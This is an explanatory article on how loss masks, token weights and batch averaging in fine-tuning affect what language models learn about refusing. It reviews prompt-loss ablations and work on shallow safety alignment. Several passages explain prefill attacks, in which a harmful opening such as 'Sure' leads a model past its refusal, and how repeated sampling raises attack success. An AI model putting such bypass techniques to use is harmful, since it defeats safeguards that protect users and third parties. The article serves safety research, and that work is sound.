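# How loss masking and token weighting in fine-tuning shape what models learn about refusing

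## How fine-tuning decides which tokens a model learns from

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples they choose. A loss mask marks which parts of each example count towards the training loss, the number that training reduces, and token weights set how much each part counts. Developers fine-tune models for many purposes, including teaching them to refuse some requests, for example by replying "I cannot help with that" when someone asks for help with a break-in. Refusal learned this way often depends on the first few words of the answer, so a model that declines a plain request may comply once its answer has begun some other way. Masks and weights affect this weakness because they determine which words of an answer the model is trained to predict, and how strongly.

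### Tokens, templates and targets

A language model processes text as tokens, which include common words, fragments of rare words, and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining trains the model to make these predictions on web-scale text. The resulting base model is good at continuing a document but poor at answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the data change, and usually the loss mask does too. Researchers call a model aligned once its training after pretraining includes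 safety.

The model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template marks who is speaking by wrapping each message in special marker tokens that name a role (system, user or assistant) and close the turn. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates until it produces a closing marker.

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?", and the response in the training data is, "I cannot help with that. If you lost your own password, I can help reset it." If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the refusal is 20 tokens long, including the closing marker. Training treats it as 20 prediction problems. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) writes each problem as a pair of a context, which is the prompt and all response tokens before position *t*, and a target, which is the token at position *t*. Almost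 every response token is first a target and then part of the context for later tokens. The table shows a few pairs, with the weights that prompt masking (no loss on the user's message or the system text) would give them.

| Context | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my neighbour's | email | 0 |
| How do I get into my neighbour's email | account | 0 |
| The whole question and the marker that opens the answer | I | 1 |
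| The same, then "I" | cannot | 1 |
| The same, then "I cannot" | help | 1 |

During fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token from the preceding tokens in the training data, not from its own output. If the training response starts with "I" but the model would have started with "Sure", it is still trained next to predict what follows "I".

Code pairs inputs with targets by shifting the sequence one place. *Loss Functions*, part of Thinking Machines' documentation for its fine-tuning service Tinker, builds the inputs by dropping the sequence's last token and the targets by dropping its first. The model therefore predicts the first token of the answer at the last position of the prompt. With a 30-token prompt and the 20-token refusal, the list of weights is 29 zeros followed by 20 ones. If the ones started one place late, the loss would leave out the opening "I" of every refusal.

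### The weighted loss

For each target the model pays a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The weighted cross-entropy loss is the weighted average of these penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\bigl(-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\bigr)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here *y*ₜ is the target at position *t*, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, θ is the model's parameters and *w*ₜ is the token weight. A loss mask is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1. Tokens with weight 0 then drop out of both sums, leaving the plain average over the tokens the developer kept.

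If the loss covers only the words "I cannot help" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their penalties are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22. With equal weights, the loss is the mean of these penalties, 1.07. Tripling the weight on "cannot" gives it three fifths of the total weight and raises the loss to 1.56. Even with equal weights, a badly predicted token changes the parameters more than a well predicted one.

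Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, only their ratios matter. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), which varied the weights of prompt and response tokens across 525 fine-tuned models, instead divides by the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The two divisors are equal for a mask, where every weight is 0 or 1. But with a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 0.5, the formula above gives the ordinary response-only loss, while the paper's formula gives half that loss and therefore smaller gradients. A reported benefit from a "lower response weight" can therefore come partly from smaller training steps, so the divisor is worth checking before comparing papers.

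### What a masked token still does

Masking the word "neighbour's" means that training never scores the model on predicting it. The word stays in view all the same. When the model predicts "cannot" it reads the whole question, and the probability it arrives at depends on whose account the question concerns. (An attention mask, which does hide tokens from other positions, is a separate device with an unfortunately similar name.)

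In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, every layer computes an internal vector at every position, and later positions use the vectors of earlier ones through attention. The loss on "cannot" therefore depends on calculations made at the position of "neighbour's". Backpropagation traces that loss back through those calculations to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to lower the loss. Masking "neighbour's" removes only the loss term for predicting it.

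The prompt's positions still contribute to the update when their losses are masked. Researchers often leave this out when they summarise the method. Chatterjee and colleagues, for example, describe the conventional loss as "backpropagating only on response tokens", which is right about where the losses arise. But even with the question fully masked, the 20 target tokens of the refusal can train the model to represent "my neighbour's email account" differently from "my email account", because the right first word of the answer depends on the difference. The same is true within an answer. If the answer in a training example begins with harmful text and the developer masks that part, the model doesn't learn to write that text but does learn what should come after it.

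### Averaging over tokens or over examples

A real batch holds many examples of very different lengths, and the developer has to decide what to divide by. Put the 20-token refusal in a batch with one helpful answer of 380 tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open model from NVIDIA, sets out the two usual choices, where *O*₍c₎ is the set of output tokens in conversation *c*, *B* is the batch and ℓₜ is the penalty on one token:

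$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in B}\sum_{t\in O_c}\ell_t}{\sum_{c\in B}|O_c|}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{samp}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c\in B}\frac{1}{|O_c|}\sum_{t\in O_c}\ell_t$$

The left-hand loss averages over all tokens, so the refusal carries 20/400 of the weight, or 5%. The right-hand loss averages within each conversation and then across conversations, so the refusal carries 50%, and each of its tokens counts ten times as much as in the left-hand loss. Both are cases of the weighted loss. Token averaging sets every weight to 1, and example averaging sets it to one divided by the length of the response. The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code for this step, in which one model drifts towards concise answers and the other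 learns to ramble.

*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) describes a compromise between token averaging and example averaging. Its model is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The paper reports that token averaging let long sequences dominate and example averaging encouraged brevity, so its rule divides each example's summed loss by the square root of the number of tokens to fill in. With the response lengths in the two-example batch, this rule gives the refusal about 19% of the weight.

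| Method | Refusal's share | Each refusal token | Each token of the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Inverse square root of length | 19% | 0.93% | 0.21% |
| Average over examples | 50% | 2.5% | 0.13% |

Under token averaging the refusal gets only 5% of the weight, but much of the other 95% has little to do with whether to refuse. Each example has one target at the first position. Token averaging gives the "I" of the refusal the same weight as the first word of the helpful answer, while example averaging gives it 19 times as much. Where the model cannot yet tell two requests apart, example averaging should therefore tilt it towards the opening of the shorter response, which in safety data will often be the refusal. This is an inference from the arithmetic, though it fits the drift towards brevity that the *LLaDA2.0-Uni* team wanted to avoid.

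NVIDIA used both averages in turn. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, a single stage of supervised fine-tuning made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers then trained in two stages, first with the token average, which produced strong reasoning, and then with the average per conversation, which restored performance on the short-output tasks and kept the reasoning. The finding may also apply to refusals, since they are short outputs and the model's fine-tuning data included refusals with a brief explanation. But NVIDIA reports the weakness only for short outputs that follow a long input, and the question about the neighbour's email is a single line. The second stage also introduced longer training examples, so the change of average may not explain all of the recovery.

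Developers can also accidentally switch from a token average to an example average. When a batch does not fit in memory, training software splits it into mini-batches and accumulates their gradients. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common bug in which the software averages within each mini-batch and then averages the results, so a mini-batch with few response tokens gets the same weight as one with many. The same distortion arises when several processors each average their own part of the batch. If the refusal and the helpful answer land in different mini-batches, a nominal token average becomes an example average, and the refusal's weight rises from 5% to 50%. The paper reports the bug in the open-source training libraries OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. Verl's maintainers fixed it in November 2025, but the other two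 libraries still had it when the paper came out in April 2026.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, had addressed the problem earlier by summing the token losses without dividing. Summing preserves the 5% share however the software splits the batch. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of post-training datasets, used Open-Instruct, a training framework that sums by default, and defends the choice by arguing that short examples should not have outsized influence on the gradient. A developer who wants the model to learn a few short refusals may want them to have that influence.

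### Defaults and options in current tools

Fine-tuning conventionally computes the loss only on the response. Chatterjee and colleagues call this the most commonly used loss for instruction tuning, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents prompt masking as the norm, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict user queries. In conversations with several turns, developers must also choose which assistant replies to train on. Some mask everything before the last assistant turn, while others mask only the user's turns and train on every reply. If an assistant answers four harmless questions and refuses the fifth, the first method trains only on the refusal and the second trains on all five responses.

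Training software does not always apply the convention by default. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a tool in the open-source library TRL, the default depends on the data's layout. If each record has separate prompt and completion fields, the loss covers only the completion. If each record is a single list of messages, a common layout for chat data, the loss covers the full sequence, including the user's words, unless the developer sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. Two teams can therefore train on different tokens even if they use the same conversations and default settings. The option also needs a chat template that marks where assistant text starts and stops, which the library adds automatically for known model families. The library masks a token by setting its label to −100, which excludes it from the loss.

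The paid services with the finest control accept one number per token. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* multiplies each token's negative log-probability by its weight and sums the results. The weights are usually 0 or 1 but can be any decimal number. Baseten's *Loss functions* describes a similar method, in which −100 drops a token and an optional weight scales the rest. Baseten also sums by default, but developers can choose to divide by the number of active positions instead. Together AI's *Fine tuning quickstart* describes custom loss masks for data the developer has already tokenized. The company's command-line tool can show which tokens in a training file will contribute to the loss, which helps developers quickly catch the mistakes described above.

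Other services set weights for whole messages or examples. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* allows a weight of 0 or 1 on each assistant message. Fireworks AI's *Weighted Training*, written for reinforcement fine-tuning, does the same for messages but also allows any number as the weight of a whole example, with negative numbers reversing the learning signal. Message-level weights cannot mask the first half of an answer and train on the second, so a developer cannot use them to show a model an answer that shifts from harmful text to a refusal without also training it on the harmful part. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on May 7, 2026, and a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* lets active customers start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

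### Terms for what the model has learned

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, whether or not it gives a reason or offers an alternative. It is one of several safe responses. The response policy in *Nemotron 3 Super*, for example, also includes pointing the user to a helpline and answering only the harmless part of a request.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model refuses to help someone who is locked out of their own email account. It can happen when the training data contains too many refusals. OpenAI warns developers that if 60% of the responses in a dataset are "I cannot answer this", but only 5% should be in actual use, the model will probably refuse too often.

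The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that end in a harmful answer under a given test condition, so lower is safer. The rate should be reported with its condition because the same model can have a low rate when evaluators simply ask and a high one when they interfere with the start of its answer.

A prefill is text that evaluators place at the start of the model's answer, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and that the model must then continue. The model uses a prefill as context, just as it uses the earlier words of a response during training. In ordinary refusal examples, those earlier words always belong to a refusal, so a prefill that begins differently tests the model on contexts those examples never contained.

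KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens, *P*, lies from another, *Q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If an aligned model opens its answer with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%, and its base model opens with each half the time, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model at that position is 0.37. The divergence of the base model from the aligned model is 0.51, so the order matters. Researchers use the divergence to find the positions in an answer where training has changed a model. It can also be used to limit how far training moves a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard penalty on divergence from the starting model, in which a larger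 coefficient β keeps the model closer to that starting point.

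## Loss on the prompt: what instruction-tuning ablations found

Prompt masking gives the user's words a weight of 0, but a developer can turn this prompt weight up like a dial. At 1 each prompt token counts as much as each response token, and lower positive values give the model less practice at predicting the question. Write λ for the prompt weight, *P* for the targets in the prompt and *R* for those in the response, with ℓₜ again the penalty on one token:

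$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda\sum_{t\in P}\ell_t+\sum_{t\in R}\ell_t}{\lambda|P|+|R|}$$

The question about the neighbour's email account has 29 target tokens and the refusal has 20. The question gets 1% of the total weight when the prompt weight is 0.01, 13% when it is 0.1, and 59% when it is 1.

Most practitioners leave the dial at 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises masking the prompt because loss on it wastes gradient signal and can make a model memorise prompts. The developers of the diffusion model iLLaDA do the opposite. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) they hide prompt tokens as well as response tokens and train the model to fill in both. (For diffusion models, "masking" a token means hiding it so that the model must predict it, roughly the reverse of a loss mask.)

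Several groups have tested the usual advice to leave the prompt out of the loss. They ran ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method and hold the rest fixed. They found that including the prompt in the loss can improve results on general benchmarks, mainly when answers are short or there are few training examples, but almost none of them looked at refusals.

### Short answers and small datasets

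OpenAI's fine-tuning service once let developers set the weight of the loss on prompt tokens, with a default of 0.01, and said this could stabilise training when responses were short. The company removed the setting in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) found no study supporting OpenAI's claim, so they tested it themselves in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*.

In one ablation, researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three versions of Alpaca, a public set of instructions with machine-written answers. They trained each model on each version with ten prompt-loss weights from 0 to 1, for a total of sixty runs, and scored each run on thirteen benchmarks. They found no significant effect of the weight in the two versions where responses were several times as long as prompts. In the third, prompts were about 179 tokens long and responses about 15, and scores rose and then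 fell as the weight increased, with the fitted curve peaking at 0.24.

Token counts explain some of the contrast. In the version with the longest responses, prompts contain about 11% of the tokens, so even with a prompt weight of 1, nearly nine tenths of the loss falls on the response. In the short-response version, a prompt weight of 0.24 is enough to put three quarters of the loss on the prompt.

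The best weight also depended on the test. On four benchmarks with multiple-choice or short answers, it was between 0.01 and 0.1 and raised scores by under two percentage points. On the two benchmarks that require long answers, scores rose until the weight was close to 1, for a gain of about twenty points.

The results counted against OpenAI's explanation, since the training loss was less steady at small positive prompt weights than at 0. Huerta-Enochian and Ko instead attribute the gains to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Small prompt weights kept the parameters closer to the pretrained model's, and weights above about 0.1 made the model less likely to reproduce training answers nearly word for word. Four standard regularisers, including weight decay and dropout, did not match the effect.

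The short-response data reverses the original examples, so the model is given an answer and has to predict the instruction behind it. This puts Alpaca's long answers in the prompt, where a positive prompt weight trains the model to write them. That alone could explain much of the twenty-point gain on long-answer tests, so there is little reason to expect the same gain when prompts are ordinary questions.

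Shi, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) by using unmodified datasets. They set the prompt weight to 1, masked only the template markers, and compared the result with prompt masking on seven datasets and 21 benchmarks. One benchmark was AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers to a request is better. On a dataset of long questions with brief answers, loss on the prompt raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 hand-picked examples with long answers, the rate barely changed, from 33.1% to 32.9%.

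LIMA was the smallest of the seven datasets, so having few examples is not enough for a gain on AlpacaEval. Size does seem to matter when the instructions are much longer than the outputs. Shi and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from one large collection, keeping the instructions about ten times as long as the outputs, and the benefit of loss on the prompt grew as the samples shrank.

They too credit reduced overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model with loss on the prompt predicted its training responses slightly worse than the model with the prompt masked (an average loss of 1.45 against 1.37) but predicted unseen responses better (1.17 against 1.32). Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model instead preserved scores on standard tasks after training on LIMA, but the win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval fell from 2.58% to 0.06% because the model had hardly learned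 to follow instructions.

### Separate weights for prompt and response

Both 2024 studies kept the response weight at 1. Chatterjee and colleagues varied it as well, in a method they call Weighted Instruction Tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WIT}}=\frac{\lambda_p\sum_{t\in P}\ell_t+\lambda_r\sum_{t\in R}\ell_t}{N}$$

Here λₚ is the prompt weight, λᵣ is the response weight and *N* is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The team varied each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, leaving out the case where both are 0. They ran all 35 settings on five base models (from 1 to 8 billion parameters) and three datasets. The datasets were LIMA, a cleaned Alpaca with 52,000 examples, and 150,000 examples from the Tülu-v2 mixture. The five benchmarks covered knowledge (MMLU), hard reasoning (BBH), conversation (AlpacaEval and MT-Bench) and following instructions in ways a program can check (IFEval).

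Ordinary prompt masking, with a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1, did not have the highest average score for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. Setting both weights to 1 scored highest for only one pair. The best setting had an average relative gain of 6.55% over prompt masking. Six pairs gained more than 10% and the other nine less than 5%, with a median between 2% and 3%. Mistral-7B on Alpaca gained the most, rising from 53.2 to 64.0 with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4.

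Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best weights using the same benchmarks on which they reported the gain, and they ran each setting once. With 35 alternatives to standard prompt masking, some will beat it by luck. Even if the weights had made no difference, prompt masking would have had about a 65% chance of not coming first for any of the 15 pairs.

They recommend a prompt weight of 0 to 0.5 and a response weight of 0.5 to 1. To support this, they count which weights performed best in each of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The table compares their counts with the shares expected if the best weights were picked at random.

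| Weights of the winning setting | Reported share | Share if winners were random |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt weight of 0.6 or less | 81% | 66% |
| Prompt weight above 0 | 57% | 86% |
| Response weight of 0.4 or more | 73% | 69% |
| Response weight of 1 | 24% | 17% |

Compared with the random shares, the second row looks more like evidence for masking the prompt, although Chatterjee and colleagues read it as strong evidence against masking. A prompt weight of 0 did best in 32 of the 75 contests, while each of the five positive weights did best in about nine. The case for lowering the response weight is also weak, at least where the prompt is masked. When the prompt weight is 0, the response weight only rescales the whole loss, and Adam, the most common optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor.

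The best weights varied by benchmark. The best prompt and response weights averaged 0.48 and 0.43 on IFEval, but 0.17 and 0.61 on BBH. Training on prompts may therefore help most when a model has to follow precise instructions. Conventional training lowered the probability that models assigned to prompts, and Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this harms the models' understanding of instructions. With data from Tülu-v2, even training on prompts alone (a response weight of 0) improved on the base model on four of the five benchmarks.

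Lower response weights also made models less sensitive to misspellings and rewordings of a prompt. This would be useful for refusals, since a harmful request can be worded in many ways, but the team measured it only on variants of Alpaca prompts.

Developers usually follow instruction tuning with preference training. Chatterjee and colleagues put all 525 models through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The average gain over prompt masking was 8.01% when they chose the loss weights that performed best after DPO, but 2.44% when they kept the weights that had performed best before it. The smaller figure is the better guide because a developer has to set the weights before DPO begins.

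The paper appears to contradict the earlier work on response length. It reports that the best prompt weight is higher for datasets with longer responses relative to their prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.50. But it has only three datasets, so without ties the coefficient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The reported 0.5 is the weakest positive result possible, which is too little evidence to overturn the findings of Huerta-Enochian and Ko and of Shi and colleagues.

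### A test on African languages

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, had a different reason to train on prompts. When a model has seen little text in a language, it can learn more of that language from the questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 school-level maths problems in nine languages, once with loss on the prompt and once without. They then tested both models on 250 questions in each of seven languages.

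The model with loss on the prompt averaged 39.4% and the masked one 38.7%, a difference of 12 questions out of 1,750. Leaving out English and French widens the gap to about two points, which fits the idea that the extra loss helps with unfamiliar languages. But the results for individual languages are mixed. The model with loss on the prompt scored six points higher in Yoruba and nearly four higher in Swahili, while the masked model did better in Igbo and slightly better in Hausa. With only one run of each kind, the comparison supports little more than trying loss on the prompt for unfamiliar languages.

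### Training without any instructions

Prompt masking leaves the question in the model's context, but response tuning deletes it from the training example, leaving only the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the answer. Response tuning therefore tests how much a model needs to be taught about the link between questions and answers, rather than how much weight the question's tokens should get.

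In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on only the responses from LIMA. On AlpacaEval, these models won about 43% of comparisons with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models won 2% to 5%.

The base models could already match answers to instructions. Given an instruction, Llama-2-7B assigned that instruction's answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer in 80% of pairs, and instruction tuning did not improve on that. But the base model does not reliably respond with an answer. Hewitt and colleagues reached a 24% win rate without fine-tuning by combining Llama-2-7B with three hand-written rules, which gradually raise the chance of ending the response, discourage repetition and shift the probabilities of 15 words.

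An, Kim and Kim (2024) extended the question to refusals in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They took 1,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, Dolly (a set of human-written examples) or LIMA and added up to 500 refusals of harmful requests. They trained one group of models on both requests and responses, and another on the responses alone. They then sent both groups harmful requests from four test sets, plus harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and had a larger model classify each answer as refusal or compliance. The table averages their results over the three datasets.

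| Model and test | Responses only, no refusals added | Responses only, 500 refusals | Requests and responses, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests refused | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests refused | 40% | 73% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful requests refused | 21% | 43% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmless requests refused | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests refused | 11% | 25% | 22% |
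| Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused | 5% | 8% | 13% |

Gemma-2-9B refused 75% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless lookalikes, though it was never trained on a request paired with a refusal. Refusals made up a third of the largest training sets, so a model that had learned only how often to refuse would have turned down about a third of each kind. Most of the ability to tell them apart must come from pretraining. The refusals did contain some clues, since many included a description of what was being refused, such as instructions for committing a crime.

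An and colleagues describe the refusal rates as approaching those of paired training, which is fair for the first two models but overstates the result for Mistral-7B. Training on more refusals did not reliably help either. With LIMA's responses alone, Mistral-7B refused 60% of harmful requests after training on 100 refusals and 41% after 500. Pairing refusals with requests makes refusal more dependable, even if the model can already recognise many harmful requests. An and colleagues let each model begin its own answer, so their rates don't show whether the models would still refuse after a prefill.

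### The missing measurement of refusals

No published ablation appears to vary the loss on the prompt and also count refusals. None of the prompt-weight studies described here counted refusals or harmful compliance. Huerta-Enochian and Ko, Chatterjee and colleagues, and Ogundepo and colleagues measured general ability or mathematics. An and colleagues counted refusals, but they removed the prompt from the context and never varied its loss.

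Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring refusal, with a score they label "Safety & Helpfulness". Loss on the prompt raised the score on four of their seven datasets and lowered it on three. The score combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with ToxiGen, built from machine-written hate speech, and a set of ethical judgements. It is a poor measure of refusal, since Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained extensively for safety, scores 51.8, while two models tuned with ordinary prompt masking on general task data score about 55.

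The omission matters because instruction tuning can damage refusals even when the data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), tuning on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples raised one aligned model's attack success rate to 83%. Most of the prompt-loss studies started from base models, which had little refusal behaviour to lose. Ogundepo and colleagues started from an aligned model, so their two runs may well have differed in how much refusal behaviour remained.

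For now, then, we can only reason about what loss on harmful prompts would teach. Most directly, the model would learn to write harmful requests after the marker that opens the user's turn. This seems fairly benign, since the model normally writes only the assistant's turn. But prompts can contain more than a request. For example, a user might paste in a threatening letter and ask for a more frightening version. With a prompt weight of 1, the model trains on writing the letter even though the example ends in a refusal. Shi and colleagues warn that toxic instructions in the training data may lead to undesirable outputs, and refusal data need harmful instructions.

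Loss on the prompt also reduces the refusal's share of the total weight. In the email example, the opening "I" has 5% of the total weight under prompt masking and 2% at a prompt weight of 1. If the prompt also included a pasted document of 2,000 tokens, the second figure would fall below 0.05%.

Regularisation from loss on the prompt could make refusal behaviour better or worse. Refusal data often pair a long request with a brief, formulaic answer, and the 2024 studies saw the most overfitting and the largest benefit from loss on the prompt in data of this kind. A model that memorises its stock refusal less might refuse fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but it might also stay closer to the base model and comply with more harmful requests. Loss on the prompt is less likely to help by improving the model's representations of the request. The response-tuning results suggest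 that base models already recognise much of what is harmful, and loss on the refusal trains those representations even when the prompt is masked.

A small experiment could settle much of this by training on one dataset that includes refusals and changing only the prompt weight. *MathShikkha* (2026), a comparison of training methods for mathematics in Bangla, by contrast keeps its mask fixed so that masking doesn't confound the comparison. The experiment would need several runs at each weight, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness varied even among five models that had been fine-tuned on Alpaca in nearly the same way.

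Researchers would also have to score refusals and harmful content separately. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model that complied with more of the test requests but gave fewer harmful answers as it trained on Alpaca. Judged by refusals alone, that model would seem to be getting less safe.

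## What makes a refusal shallow, and how shallowness is measured

Two models can both refuse every plain harmful request and still behave very differently when their response begins with an unusual word. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case that makes this difference precise.

Take a harmful request *x* and one harmful answer to it, *h*. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

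$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this answer on its own and looks perfectly safe when tested with plain requests. But if the first token is already in place, the model is certain to write the rest. For example, if asked how to get into a neighbour's email account, it would never start with "Sure", but it would give full instructions if its answer already began with "Sure".

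Real models don't reduce the probability of a harmful opening to 0. If that probability is 1% and harmful openings always lead to harmful answers, a test that samples one answer per request will measure an attack success rate of about 1%. Someone who samples 100 answers to the same request has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Their definition concerns probabilities, but it should have a behavioural result, which is shallow refusals that depend on the opening tokens and mostly fail when those tokens are different. Shallow alignment and shallow refusals usually occur together, though either can occur without the other.

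Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn the definition into two conditions on the next-token distributions after the first *t* tokens of a response:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{aligned}})<\varepsilon_1\ \text{ for } t<t_1,\qquad \lVert p_{\text{aligned}}-p_{\text{base}}\rVert<\varepsilon_2\ \text{ for } t>t_2$$

The aligned model matches its safety training data early in the response and the base model later on. The conditions must hold however small ε₁ and ε₂ are, so this too is an idealisation. Neither condition depends on harm, and matching the base model is dangerous only where the base model would continue with harmful content. After "I cannot help with that", a base model normally keeps refusing, so safety training has little left to change.

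### Position bias and the style hypothesis

Papers often cite shallow refusal together with two similar ideas. The first is refusal position bias, a property of training data. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that in ordinary safety data, words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" nearly always appear within the first few tokens of the response. A model trained on such data has to decide whether to refuse from the request alone, even when the harm only becomes obvious partway through the answer, and it gets no practice at refusing later.

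The paper also counts where refusals occur in two models' responses to 800 queries from six kinds of attack. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens in 478 responses and after them in 2. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and 2. Of the 322 responses in which the smaller model did not refuse within the first five tokens, fewer than 1% contained a later refusal. These counts complement tests with prefills because the models began the answers themselves. But they may overstate the problem, because some of the responses without refusals were probably harmless or useless and gave the model nothing to refuse.

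The other idea is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. *LIMA* (2023), which introduced the small dataset of that name, proposes that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. The hypothesis is about what alignment adds, while shallowness is about which part of the answer alignment changes. If a model learned to stop at any point in an answer and give a stock apology, the change would be superficial in style but not shallow. A model could also learn a subtle new judgement about requests and express it only in the first word of its answer, which would be shallow but not superficial.

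Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much a change of style can achieve. They froze every transformer layer of the Llama-2-7B base model and trained only an adjustment to its final linear layer, which turns the last internal vector into a score for each token. They trained the adjusted model to imitate the predictions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned version. On harmful questions, its average harm score fell from 3.84 to 1.00, matching the chat model's. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, about halfway to the chat model's 23.0%.

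For safety on plain requests, then, the base model already processed the question well enough, which fits the response-tuning results of An and colleagues. This result doesn't show what the adjusted model would do after a harmful opening. Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment removed nearly all the divergence from the chat model over roughly the first ten tokens and much less of it later.

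### What a refusal opening does to a base model

In 2024, Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which are now old models. They used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in eleven categories. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

The team tested how much these phrases affect an answer by placing them at the start of the two base models' answers and letting the models continue. GPT-4 scored each result for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

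| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the best opening, the base models are nearly as safe on this test as their aligned versions, which scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied. Qi and colleagues explain that text that starts with a refusal seldom goes on to comply, a pattern any model learns in pretraining. The wording matters because some openings commit the writer to refusing more than others. An apology can introduce a late reply or a partial answer, while "I apologize, but I cannot" can introduce little except a refusal.

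The experiment shows that training could take a shortcut by only making a refusal opening likely after harmful requests, since the base model already tends to complete the refusal from there. It does not show that real training works this way. The base model is also not safe in any useful sense, because the researchers chose when to supply the opening. Given the same four or five words after a harmless question, it would presumably decline that too. Training still has to teach the model which requests call for the opening.

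### Where aligned and base models differ

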